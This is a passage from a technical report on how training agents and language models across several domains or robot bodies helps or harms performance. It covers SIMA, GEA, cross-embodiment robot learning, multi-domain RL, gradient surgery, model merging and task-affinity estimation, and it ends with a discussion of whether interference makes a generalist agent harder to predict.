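The first version of SIMA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained to follow instructions such as "go to the spaceship" in 3D games, is a good test of both predictions. It learned by imitating human players, so there were no specialist agents to distil. According to *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), it outperformed agents trained on a single environment by 67% on average, and by a significant margin in each of the seven environments tested. The comparison is demanding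 for the generalist because nearly all the agents had the same number of training steps, and the specialists could spend all of theirs on one environment.

The team also trained agents on every environment except one. On the one left out, these agents averaged about 90% of the specialists' level (Google DeepMind, 2024). An agent that had only stored a separate policy for each training environment would have had none for the missing one. The parts of the network that process images had been pretrained on data from most of these environments, which may have helped. That data did not include *Goat Simulator 3*, though, and the agent that had not trained on the game still did about as well there as the specialist. The specialists tended to be better at actions particular to their game, while the agents that had not trained on it tended to be better at skills common to many games, such as walking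 down a hill.

The SIMA result is strong evidence of positive transfer, although the specialists were not very capable. Even SIMA succeeded only 34% of the time on a set of tasks in *No Man's Sky*, compared with 60% for experienced players. Weak baselines leave more room for other data to help, as Wang and colleagues pointed out about small datasets. Each specialist's score also came from a single training run.

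*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a successor built on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. The new agent roughly doubled the first version's success rate in its training environments. It also did better in two games held out of training. In one of them, Minecraft, it completed tasks of 26 out of 50 types. Before learning from gameplay, the small Gemini model it was based on completed only 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, so knowledge from text was not enough on its own. Some of the success in Minecraft probably comes from text, because people have written so much about the game.

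Training on games made SIMA 2 worse at other tasks. Relative to the original Gemini model, its benchmark scores fell by 8% in coding, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science, even though DeepMind mixed some of Gemini's original training data with the gameplay. The team describes the losses as minor, which is fair for coding but understates the drop in science. These losses are closer to catastrophic forgetting than to negative transfer. The game results compare SIMA 2 with its predecessor, people and Gemini, so they don't show whether a Gemini model trained on just one game would play that game better.

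The agent most like Gato is GEA, which Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) introduced in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*. It controls robot arms, navigates buildings, plays video games and operates phone apps. Unlike Gato, it started as a pretrained model that could already interpret text and images. To test for transfer, the team trained 500-million-parameter versions either on one domain or on several together, each for 40,000 updates. The joint model did better on all five benchmarks, but three more joint training runs with different random seeds gave less favourable results.

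| Benchmark | One domain | All domains | All domains, mean of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN (robot arm) | 35.5% | 48.0% | 43.8% |
| Procgen (video games) | 23.7% | 24.5% | 27.2% |
| AndroidControl (phone apps) | 48.9% | 50.5% | 49.2% |
| BabyAI (navigation) | 82.1% | 84.7% | 81.7% |
| Habitat Pick (mobile robot) | 54.5% | 57.0% | 49.5% |

The gain on CALVIN is large in both columns, and the gain on Procgen is probably real. The differences for phone apps and BabyAI are within the usual variation between runs. On Habitat Pick, the average of the three seeds is five points below the specialist. Training on pairs of domains gave similar results, with CALVIN and Procgen benefiting greatly from other data and Habitat Pick and BabyAI showing negative transfer from several partners. Szot and colleagues conclude that training on everything helped on all five benchmarks, but their repeat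 runs support a more mixed conclusion.

Even the improvement on CALVIN has more than one possible explanation. Its dataset contains about 18,000 demonstrations, and a specialist that spends all 40,000 updates on it draws hundreds of examples from each demonstration. The specialist may have memorised the demonstrations. If so, part of the improvement from training on other domains could have come from preventing memorisation, not from learning anything about moving a robot arm.

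GEA's larger, seven-billion-parameter version also lost skill at Atari. After learning by imitation, it was trained with RL on Habitat Pick, Procgen and a planning task. Its Atari score fell from 40.3 to 32.7, although it continued to imitate recordings of Atari play during the RL training. The average across tasks outside the RL training still rose slightly, from 69.5 to 70.5.

### One model for several robot bodies

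Robots provide another test because two robots may need different movements to do the same job. Training one model on several kinds of robot is called cross-embodiment learning. One of the best-known attempts used Open X-Embodiment, a collection of data from 22 robots. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that a model trained on the combined data beat the original method in four of five settings with little data. Where a robot had plenty of its own data, the combined model did not beat a version trained for that robot. This fits Wang and colleagues' point about small datasets.

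Sharing data can also help robots with different hands. *Latent Action Diffusion for Cross-Embodiment Manipulation* (2025) trained one policy for a humanlike hand and a two-fingered gripper. In a block-stacking task, joint training raised the success rate for picking up the first block by 25 percentage points for the hand and 13 for the gripper. In another task, the hand had an extra camera on its wrist. Joint training again helped the hand, but the policy came to rely on the wrist camera, which limited the gripper's gain. The two robots' actions had a common format, so the obstacle was the difference in their camera views.

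*Being-H0.5* (2026) describes a single model trained on tasks for five real robots, then tested on combinations of robot and task for which it had no data. It sometimes succeeded, which a model that only stored separate policies would have trouble doing. The paper reports only that the success rate was above zero, so this is a sign of shared skill but not yet a useful ability.

A model can succeed on a new robot without having trained on many kinds of robots. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that a model pretrained on just one kind of robot could adapt well to others, and suggested that good data from a single source can be a practical alternative to a varied collection. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) likewise found that demonstrations chosen to correspond across robots helped more than simply adding variety. It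 also notes that the cause of a gain can be hard to identify, because a policy may have learned useful movements from another robot, learned a general plan for the task, or just benefited from seeing more varied images.

The most striking case of negative transfer comes from Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*. They taught 16 simulated robots to walk using offline RL, which learns from recorded attempts and gives more weight to actions that seem to have led to higher rewards. They trained a separate policy for each robot and one policy for all 16. Some datasets came entirely from skilled walkers. In others, 70% of the data came from early in training, when the robots walked badly. The table shows the rewards for five of the robots. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between each robot's gradient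 and the other robots' gradients when most of the data was poor.

| Robot | Skilled data, alone | Skilled data, joint | Mostly poor data, alone | Mostly poor data, joint | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 (four legs) | 53.5 | 53.5 | 13.8 | 52.4 | 0.102 |
| ANYmal B (four legs) | 49.8 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 47.8 | 0.070 |
| Unitree H1 (two legs) | 54.1 | 53.4 | 54.5 | 6.0 | 0.097 |
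| Unitree G1 (two legs) | 79.1 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 0.9 | 0.088 |
| Talos (two legs) | 108.4 | 108.4 | 3.3 | 10.2 | 0.088 |
| Mean of all 16 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 39.4 | 37.6 | 0.097 |

When the training data showed skilled behavior, joint training barely reduced performance. When the data was mostly poor, joint training greatly improved the Go2's performance but severely worsened that of the H1 and G1, which had walked well when trained alone. The mean score fell by less than two points.

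Abe and colleagues consider conflicting gradients a primary cause. They found that gradients pointed in opposing directions more often as the share of poor data and the variety of robots increased. But the average similarities in the table don't show which robots got worse. The G1 and Talos have the same value, yet the G1's performance collapsed and Talos improved, while the ANYmal B has a lower value and was almost unaffected. The team also points out that nine of the 16 robots had four legs, so two-legged robots had less data from similar robots to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation either, because Talos has two legs and still improved.

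As a remedy, they grouped robots with similar bodies and updated the policy on one group at a time, which improved results by up to 39.8%. Grouping could reduce conflict, but it would also stop the four-legged robots from dominating each update, so the improvement doesn't show which problem was responsible. In a separate experiment, the team pretrained a policy on the other 15 robots and then fine-tuned it on the G1 alone. The G1 learned faster than it did from scratch, so data from other robots could help it when it didn't have to share the final policy with them.

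## When training language models on several domains helps or hurts

Developers usually want one language model that can solve mathematics problems, write code, follow instructions, use software tools and hold a conversation, and they often train these skills with RL. Two studies from February 2026 differ on how much the skills interfere with each other. *To Mix or To Merge* found little interference in a model trained on five domains together. Cai, Liang and colleagues, in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found persistent performance losses when they combined mathematics with open-ended chat.

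Both studies used versions of GRPO, an RL method in which the model makes a group of several attempts at each question. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

### Five domains with little interference

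*To Mix or To Merge* fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on about 14 million examples from several domains. The researchers then trained five specialists from the fine-tuned model, each with 400 steps of RL on one domain, and a joint model with 1,000 steps of RL on all five. For each benchmark, the table compares the joint model with the specialist in that benchmark's domain.

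| Domain | Benchmark | Specialist | Joint model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME'24 | 77.7 | 81.2 | +3.5 |
| Mathematics | AIME'25 | 70.4 | 73.4 | +3.0 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench v5 | 65.0 | 63.2 | −1.8 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench v6 | 58.9 | 56.6 | −2.3 |
| Science | Humanity's Last Exam | 6.3 | 7.2 | +0.9 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 53.8 | 53.6 | −0.2 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 90.9 | 93.5 | +2.6 |
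| Instruction following | IFBench | 59.5 | 61.2 | +1.7 |
| Tool use | BFCL v3 | 59.1 | 60.7 | +1.6 |

The joint model trained for more steps than any specialist but for fewer in each domain. If it sampled questions in proportion to dataset size, it trained for the equivalent of about 250 steps on mathematics, 220 on coding and 120 on tool use, compared with 400 for each specialist. It still outperformed the mathematics and tool-use specialists, which is good evidence that training on the other domains helped. Its losses in coding may come from less coding training rather than from interference.

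The study also compared the two approaches at roughly equal compute. The researchers trained five specialists for 200 steps each and merged them into one model, which averaged 57.0 across the nine benchmarks. The joint model, trained for the same total number of steps, averaged 61.2. This comparison is useful for a developer who needs a single model, but it doesn't measure transfer, because merging may have harmed the specialists' skills.

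Some skills carried over between domains without joint training. RL on mathematics alone raised the GPQA-Diamond science score from 42.7 to 58.5, above the science specialist's 53.8. In contrast, none of the four specialists trained on other domains was noticeably better at tool use than their shared starting model, but the joint model beat the tool-use specialist. The other domains seem to have helped with tool use only when the model was also trained on it.

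Scores on individual problems changed more than the average scores did. AIME'25 has 30 problems, and the researchers gave the mathematics specialist and the joint model 64 attempts at each. They report that joint training improved results on 16 problems, worsened them on 11 and left three unchanged, but their table of scores shows 12 better, nine worse and nine unchanged. Rounding can't explain the mismatch, because the table would show a difference of even one attempt.

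The joint model beat the specialist by three points on AIME'25, but it would have done worse overall without three problems on which it gained 41 to 50 percentage points. Its success rate rose from 5% to 55% on one problem and fell from 81% to 58% on another. The three-point lead is therefore weak evidence of a broad improvement in mathematics and a poor predictor of how the model will do on any one problem.

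The joint model was also much worse at checking its own reasoning. Each model judged its own solutions, either from the final answer alone or from the reasoning alone. Before RL, the model averaged 83.3 at judging its reasoning. The specialists averaged between 77.0 and 91.1, with the tool-use specialist highest, but the joint model averaged 58.1. Its score for judging final answers was 73.9, slightly higher than before RL.

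The lowest score was on IFEval, where the joint model got 27.5 for judging its reasoning even though 93.5% of its answers were correct. If the judging score is simple accuracy, the model must have erred mostly by rejecting good work, because it produced little bad work to accept. An agent with this fault would waste effort redoing correct steps, but it wouldn't necessarily miss its mistakes.

*To Mix or To Merge* treats the decline as a sign of interference between domains. Longer training is another possible cause, since the joint model had 1,000 steps of RL and each specialist had 400. The researchers counted any reply without a readable verdict as a rejection, so part of the decline may also come from the joint model failing to state its verdict in the required form.

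### Mathematics and open-ended chat

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with RL, without SFT first. In mathematics, the model earned a reward only for a correct answer in the required format. In chat, a separate reward model gave each response a numerical score estimating how much people would like it. Both the specialists and the joint models went through each domain's data twice, so the comparison uses the same model size and the same amount of data per task. The table shows average scores for Qwen.

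| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Plain mixture | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Mixture with global gradient surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 |
| Mixture with modular gradient surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 |

The plain mixture was 2.4 points behind the mathematics specialist and 9.9 behind the chat specialist. Changing the proportions didn't solve the problem. Even a mixture with 90% mathematics data did worse at mathematics than the mathematics specialist.

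Nearly all of the drop in the chat average came from one of the three benchmarks, AlpacaEval, which measures how often a language-model judge prefers the model's response to a reference response. The specialist scored 57.2 on it and the mixture scored 26.2. The mixture did slightly better than the specialist on WildBench (47.1 against 44.7) and slightly worse on creative writing (40.7 against 41.7).

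Adding a third domain also seems to have removed the loss in chat performance. When Cai and colleagues trained a model on a plain mixture of instruction following, mathematics and chat, it scored 49.3 on chat, above the chat specialist. It scored 59.3 on mathematics, two points below the mathematics specialist. Training on mathematics therefore doesn't always harm chat, even with the same model and rewards.

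Training on one domain after another caused two kinds of harm. The first was forgetting, with a later round of mathematics lowering the chat score from 47.9 to 41.0. An earlier round could also make the next domain harder to learn. After training on mathematics, the model reached only 38.3 on chat, almost ten points below a model trained on chat from the start.

Cai and colleagues attribute the second problem to changes in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Training on chat raised entropy, while training on mathematics usually lowered it, leaving the model with less variety to explore during chat training. They recommend training first on the domain that keeps entropy higher, here chat.

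Their own results for Llama don't support this as a general rule. Training Llama on chat and then mathematics, rather than the reverse, lowered its chat score from 31.0 to −0.1 and raised its mathematics score by only four points. With three domains on Qwen, the order mattered far more. Training on mathematics, chat and then instruction following left a mathematics score of 0.9, compared with 59.9 when the first two were swapped.

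The mathematics score may have fallen to 0.9 because the model stopped writing answers in a form that the grader could read, rather than because it forgot how to do mathematics. Its average on general knowledge and logic was 35.3, higher than in the other training order. In preliminary tests, mathematics scores also dropped sharply during later chat training unless the mathematics reward had enforced a strict answer format.

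Cai and colleagues found that the gradients for mathematics and chat often conflicted, but the amount of conflict varied between modules, such as the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. They proposed modular gradient surgery, which applies the PCGrad projection separately within each module. Suppose the two gradients have an inner product of −1 in one module and +4 in another. The total is positive, so ordinary PCGrad changes nothing, while the modular version corrects the gradients in the first module. If the values are −5 and +2, the total is negative, and ordinary PCGrad may change the gradients in both modules, including the one where the domains agree, while the modular version changes only those in the first.

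The extra calculation took about 163 seconds in a 30-hour run. Across all benchmarks, including instruction following and general knowledge, modular surgery beat the plain mixture by 4.5 points on Qwen and 4.3 on Llama. But ordinary PCGrad, called global surgery in the study, gained 3.8 and 4.2 points, so working module by module added little. With three domains, the modular version gained 5.3 points on Llama and only 0.4 on Qwen, where plain mixing had already done well.

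These gains fit the conflict explanation but don't establish it. Projection also changes how much weight each task gets, which was a concern in the earlier dispute over multitask optimisers. The study tested only three mixing ratios for the plain mixture, so a more thorough search over weights and learning rates might have narrowed the gap.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, tested whether gradient conflict predicts the damage from the next update. The gradients agreed in nine of 16 trials, yet some of those nine still had substantial damage. Backtracking, in which one update lowers a token's probability and the next raises it again, was a somewhat better predictor. Its correlation with later damage was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.69, so the relationship could be quite weak. A training method designed to reduce backtracking beat modular surgery by 5.7%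 on a model with 30 billion parameters.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The baselines make the disagreement harder to explain. The joint model in *To Mix or To Merge* had less training in each domain than the specialists did, while Cai and colleagues' joint models had as much as their specialists. If the amount of training were the main difference, Cai and colleagues should have found less negative transfer.

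The choice of model is not a good explanation either. Cai and colleagues found problems with both Qwen and Llama. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a close relative of the model in *To Mix or To Merge*, and found that joint training did clearly worse than separate training in mathematics, chat and instruction following, with a smaller gap in coding.

The amount of earlier training may matter more. Before RL began in *To Mix or To Merge*, the model had already been trained to answer questions, write code and call tools. The models in the other study had to learn a response format and two domains at once. *To Mix or To Merge* acknowledges that its SFT stage may have made transfer easier. But *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* started from a version of Qwen3-4B already trained extensively in reasoning, and joint RL on mathematics, coding, question answering and creative writing still left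 it worse at mathematics than a specialist.

Similar domains seem more likely to help one another, but dissimilar ones sometimes do too. In *To Mix or To Merge*, RL on mathematics, coding or science generally improved the other two. In *RM-OPD* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers, adding coding to mathematics was fairly harmless, but adding safety judgments caused conflict. However, joint training improved both instruction following and tool use, which are quite unlike mathematics.

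Similarity between domains can also increase the damage. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* trained a model on coding, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score fell from 66.5 to 59.9 after question answering, then to 57.7 after creative writing. Mathematics and question answering shared more of their most-used neurons than any other pair of domains, while creative writing shared few with any other domain. Domains that rely on the same parts of a network have more opportunity to help or harm each other. Training on coding and mathematics made mostly compatible changes to the neurons both altered, while training on mathematics and question answering made opposing changes in some layers.

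The kind of reward is another plausible cause. *To Mix or To Merge* used rules to check answers, run programs and verify that the model had met each instruction. Chat has no such test, and a reward model's scores may favour a style of response that conflicts with careful reasoning. But Cai and colleagues used the same kind of chat reward in their three-domain mixture without an average loss on chat. These studies changed the domain and the reward together, so they can't show which was responsible. A direct test would be to train on the same questions with two kinds of reward.

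### Training in stages and merging specialists

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, argue that RL causes much less conflict between tasks than SFT does. They trained models on mathematics, science, coding and logic puzzles, then compared several ways of combining the domains. The table shows the average change in score from the original model, in percentage points.

| Training | SFT, 1.5 billion parameters | RL, 1.5 billion parameters | SFT, 7 billion parameters | RL, 7 billion parameters |
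|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | +5.5 | +9.3 | +3.8 | +6.5 |
| One mixture | +5.2 | +8.9 | +4.7 | +5.6 |
| One domain after another | −8.3 | +10.2 | −11.7 | +7.5 |
| Specialists merged by adding their changes | −9.2 | +6.6 | −16.4 | +3.3 |

RL's advantage over SFT is large when training happens in stages or when separate specialists are merged. It disappears when the training data is mixed, which is the usual setting for measuring negative transfer. With the smaller model, mixing lowered SFT's score by 0.3 points and RL's by 0.4 relative to the specialists. With the larger model, mixing raised SFT's score by 0.9 points and lowered RL's by 0.9. These results are evidence that RL preserves earlier skills better, but not that it reduces interference when a model trains on several domains at once.

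Forgetting can't fully explain why performance collapsed when SFT was done in stages. Logic puzzles came last, yet the smaller model's score on them fell from 31 to 11. SFT on logic puzzles alone raised the score to 37. The earlier stages seem to have left the model less able to learn from the last one, much as Cai and colleagues found that training on mathematics limited later progress in chat.

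RL in stages isn't always safe either. The four domains in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* all involve reasoning toward a checkable answer. Sequential RL caused clear losses in the experiments with chat and in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*. In that second case, a short extra round of mathematics training raised the mathematics score from 57.7 to 66.0, almost back to its earlier peak, with limited changes in the other domains. The skill returned so quickly that training after that peak had probably disrupted it without erasing it.

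Developers have drawn different conclusions about the order in which to train on domains. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that training on one domain after another eroded earlier gains. The developers therefore mixed reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general requests in every stage of RL, and adjusted the proportions from stage to stage.

Merging avoids the question of training order because each specialist trains separately. The simplest method averages the specialists' parameters. Another, TIES, discards small changes and picks one direction for any parameter that some specialists raised and others lowered, then combines the remaining changes. In *To Mix or To Merge*, simple averaging had a mean score of 53.7 across the nine benchmarks, while TIES had 61.0, close to the joint model's 61.2.

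In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of specialist models in mathematics, coding, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking. Merging with TIES reduced the performance of specialists trained with SFT by 19% on average, and of those trained with RL by 7%. RL had the same advantage with three RL algorithms and with models of 3 billion to 24 billion parameters.

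The comparison wasn't entirely even, because Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model on mathematics, coding and instruction following before RL, so the RL specialists already shared these skills. The largest loss among the RL specialists, 24%, was on logic puzzles, which the fine-tuning didn't cover. But the fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. RL raised the instruction-following score to 90.0, far above the SFT specialist's 63.9, and it was still 90.0 after merging.

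A developer can also distil the specialists into one student model. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns from how likely a specialist would be to write each token. This method produced the best merged model in *To Mix or To Merge*, with an average score of 61.6. *RM-OPD* reports a bigger advantage. Its distilled model outperformed mixed RL, and it beat the specialists on safety judgments and on the overall average.

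Distilling separate specialists into one model can again give some domains more influence than others. *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that domains with longer responses, or with a larger gap between teacher and student, could unbalance the shared training. Training specialists separately therefore only postpones the choice of how to weight the domains.

### Why RL updates may conflict less

Ren and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect smaller updates from RL. In the simplest version of RL, the advantage A is the reward r minus its average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. It multiplies the gradient, so a small advantage means a small update. Since the average absolute value of a quantity can't exceed its root mean square,

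E|A| ≤ √E[A²] = √Var(r)

The average size of the advantage is therefore at most the standard deviation of the reward. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and the success rate is p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The average size of the advantage is exactly 2p(1 − p), which becomes 2√(p(1 − p)) after GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| Success rate | Upper bound | Exact average | Average after GRPO's division |
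|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

RL changes the model less and less as the model learns to answer a question correctly. SFT gives an example the same weight however well the model already does, so it keeps pushing the model toward the example's exact wording even if the model can already answer correctly in its own words. SFT on one task can therefore interfere with another task more than RL can.

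The measured changes to the parameters fit this account. In mathematics, the total change had a length of 6.50 after SFT and 0.78 after RL. SFT on the model's own correct answers gave 2.36, so much of the reduction comes from training on the model's own outputs. The learning rate for SFT was also five times that for RL, which probably explains part of the difference.

Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the inner product of two tasks' gradients. In GRPO, the advantages within a group of attempts sum to zero, so whatever the attempts' gradients share cancels and only their differences affect the update. The expected inner product for tasks i and j is at most VᵢVⱼ in absolute value, where Vᵢ measures how much the gradients vary between attempts at the same question in task i. For SFT, the limit is MᵢMⱼ, where M measures the full length of the gradients. In their experiments,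 V was around 0.01 and M around 7.

A smaller inner product doesn't by itself mean less harm for the same amount of learning. To first order, a task's progress on its own loss depends on the squared length of its gradient, which in RL is limited by the same V. RL could therefore disturb other tasks less only because it takes smaller steps. The angle between gradients is more informative, and RL also did better on this measure, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.001 compared with 0.1 for SFT.

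Tasks can interfere even when their gradients are at right angles. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, the gradients for mathematics and question answering had a similarity near zero, yet the mathematics score fell by almost seven points during training on question answering. Curvature may explain this. If an update δ is at right angles to the mathematics gradient, the first-order change in the mathematics loss is zero, but a second-order change of about ½δᵀHδ remains, where H describes the curvature of the loss. The researchers selected a direction from the changes that training on question answering had made to the model. They found that the mathematics loss curved four to seven times as strongly along it as along random directions, so a small update in that direction can do considerable damage.

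The advantage also may not shrink for chat. Ren and colleagues' proof that it vanishes under GRPO covers only rewards with a fixed set of possible values, such as pass or fail. A reward model gives continuous scores, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation however small it becomes. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average absolute advantage stays at about 0.8 even when all the responses are nearly equally good. Chat training could therefore keep changing the shared parameters after mathematics training had almost stopped changing them.

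Cai and colleagues found more damage in chat than in mathematics, where this would lead one to expect the most. Their models were also far from mastering mathematics. At a success rate of 60%, the average absolute advantage under GRPO is 0.98, almost the maximum, so mathematics would still have been producing large updates. Merging did not prevent the damage either. When they averaged the parameters of the two RL specialists, the merged model scored 59.6 on mathematics but only 6.9 on chat, compared with 47.9 for the chat specialist.

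## Whether interference makes a generalist harder to predict

A model can be bad at a task and still be predictable, as long as people know that it is bad at it. A pocket calculator can't write poems, and this surprises nobody. Negative transfer makes an agent less predictable only if the damage falls where people don't expect it. Whether it does depends partly on the meaning of "predictable", which has at least four senses:

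- The agent's average score is stable, so it will be about the same on a new sample of similar tasks.
- The agent's scores vary little from task to task.
- Performance on some tasks is a good basis for forecasting performance on others.
- Users can anticipate when the agent will fail.

Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time on half of its tasks and 45% of the time on the rest. Its average stays at 70%, but its scores vary widely across tasks. If the weak half is all the tasks that involve images, the agent's performance on a new task is easy to forecast, and users soon learn what to avoid. If the weak half has no visible pattern, the average and the variation are the same, but both forecasts and users' expectations fail. For safety, forecasts and users' expectations matter more than the average or the variation, because an operator who can foresee a failure can check the agent's work or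 give the task to someone else.

### The argument from uneven transfer

The case that interference makes generalists less predictable has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Joint training changes performance unevenly, helping some tasks and harming others.
2. Nobody can foresee these changes from how similar the tasks look.
3. Evaluations cover only a few of the tasks that an agent meets in use.
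4. So a generalist will fail at tasks where its evaluators expected it to succeed.

Plenty of evidence supports the claim that the changes are uneven, from the walking robots to the language models trained with RL. But uneven changes don't have to make the resulting scores more uneven. A generalist's score on a task is the specialist's score plus transfer, or Jᵢ = Sᵢ + Tᵢ, so across tasks

Var(J) = Var(S) + Var(T) + 2 Cov(S, T)

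If joint training mostly helps the tasks on which specialists do badly, the covariance is negative, and the generalist's scores may vary less than the specialists'.

The changes can also be small compared with the existing differences between benchmarks. Across the nine benchmarks in *To Mix or To Merge*, the standard deviation is 21.9 points for the specialists' scores, 22.6 for the joint model's, and only 1.9 for transfer itself. Nearly all of the variation in scores comes from some benchmarks being harder than others. A forecaster might predict the specialists' scores with a typical error of five points. If transfer is unrelated to the forecaster's errors, the same forecasts, adjusted for the average gain, would have a typical error of less than 5.5 points for the joint model.

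This calculation uses averages over whole benchmarks, but joint training changed the success rate on single AIME problems by as much as 50 points. Interference can also be far larger. When most of the training data was poor, joint training made Abe and colleagues' H1 robot walk so much worse that any forecast based on the specialist would be badly wrong. How much uneven transfer reduces predictability therefore depends on its size, which varies greatly between experiments.

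### Similarity as a guide to transfer

Standley and colleagues tested whether similar tasks train well together. Their five main tasks were labelling objects, estimating depth and which way each surface faces (its "normal"), finding edges and finding distinctive points. They trained a separate network on each possible combination of tasks. For each pair, they compared the joint network with two specialists half its size, which together needed as much arithmetic per image as the joint network.

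Training a network of about four million parameters on depth and surface normals together made performance 0.5% worse on average, even though both tasks describe three-dimensional shape. The best pair was surface normals and edges, with a gain of 4%. In an earlier study of how well a network trained for one of these tasks could be adapted to another, depth and surface normals were the closest pair. Across all ten pairs, the correlation between those measurements and the benefit of joint training was −0.12.

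The results didn't carry over to a network of 16.5 million parameters either. Training with object labelling made edge detection 35% worse in the small network and 28% better in the large one. Across the 20 effects of one task on another, the correlation between the two networks was 0.08.

These correlations come from very few tasks. With 20 values, a measured correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true one from about −0.4 to 0.5. Some of Standley and colleagues' other results suggest that similarity matters. In a second set of five tasks, four were closely related 3D tasks, and 11 of the 12 effects among them were positive. The fifth task, reproducing the input image, mostly harmed the others. Longpre and colleagues' results for Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese also fit this pattern.

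Another regularity had little to do with similarity. Training with surface normals improved the other task in 15 of 16 cases, while performance on surface normals itself usually fell. A developer who knew this could predict transfer better than one who judged only by how alike two tasks look. Apparent similarity is therefore an unreliable guide to transfer, but the evidence doesn't show that it is useless.

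### Measuring which tasks help each other

A developer can also measure task affinity, or how much training on one task helps another. The direct method is to train a network on every combination of tasks, but n tasks have 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 31 for five tasks and more than a billion for 30. Standley and colleagues tried two shortcuts. In the first, they trained a network briefly on every combination and assumed that the early ranking would last. In the second, they trained networks only on single tasks and pairs, then estimated a task's result in a larger group by averaging its results when paired with each of the others.

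Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, needed only one training run for their estimates. Their method, TAG, trains all the tasks together and regularly takes a trial step on one task alone to see how the other tasks' losses change. The affinity of task i for task j is

Zᵢ→ⱼ = 1 − Lⱼ(after the step on i) / Lⱼ(before it)

If the step on task i lowers task j's loss from 2.00 to 1.98, the affinity is 0.01. TAG averages this number over all of training because the relationships between tasks change. In the first steps, nearly every task seems to help every other, and differences appear soon afterwards.

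To check the estimates, Fifty and colleagues chose nine attributes from the CelebA photographs and trained networks on all 511 combinations. They compared the partner that TAG picked for each attribute with the best and worst available. The benefit of TAG's choice correlated at 0.93 with the benefit of the best choice, but the correlation falls to 0.63 without one attribute that gained far more than the rest. TAG found the best partner for two of the nine attributes and the worst partner for one. On average, its choices were 1.8% better than random, compared with 2.9% for the best ones.

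| Method | Training required | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping (Standley and colleagues) | Every combination, on a fifth of the data | Correlation of 0.49 with final loss | About 5% of a full search |
| Averaging pairs (Standley and colleagues) | Single tasks and pairs | Groups nearly as good as the best ones | About 55% of a full search for five tasks |
| TAG (Fifty and colleagues) | One joint run with trial steps | About 60% of the possible gain from choosing partners | 12 to 22 times faster than averaging pairs |

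Which tasks train well together also depends on details of training, so a developer could not look up the affinity of two tasks as a fixed property. Fifty and colleagues found the best task groups at double the original learning rate, then trained models on those groups at the original rate. These models were 1.2% to 3.2% less accurate than models trained on the best groups for that rate.

Newer methods try to reduce the cost further. *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (2024) replaces repeated multitask training with estimates based on gradients. Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, object that TAG's extra steps can cost as much as training many separate networks and that it measures only pairs. Their own score uses gradients that joint training computes anyway. In its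 simplest form it is

η(gᵢ · gⱼ) / Lⱼ

which is a first-order estimate of the share of task j's loss that a step on task i removes.

This score relies on the same inner product that defines gradient conflict, and conflict predicted accuracy poorly in Mueller and colleagues' experiments. Ayman and colleagues also warn that their score oversimplifies how tasks interact. They therefore train a limited number of task groups, measure the gains, and fit a curve that converts scores into predicted gains. A second model corrects the remaining errors based on which tasks are in the group. The combined method predicted gains better than earlier methods on several benchmarks, but it still requires training some task groups.

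All of these methods require access to the training process, which outside evaluators rarely have. But an evaluator with a finished agent doesn't need to predict transfer for a task that is easy to test, because the agent's score on that task already reflects any harm from joint training. Unforeseeable transfer is therefore a problem mainly for tasks that nobody tests.

### Forecasting performance on untested tasks

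No evaluation can include every task that people will give a general agent, but results on the tested tasks may be enough to predict performance on the others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, studied how far such predictions can extend. They collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and had a language model rate each question on 18 scales. Most of the scales measure how much a question requires a particular ability or field of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or natural science. A 19th rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

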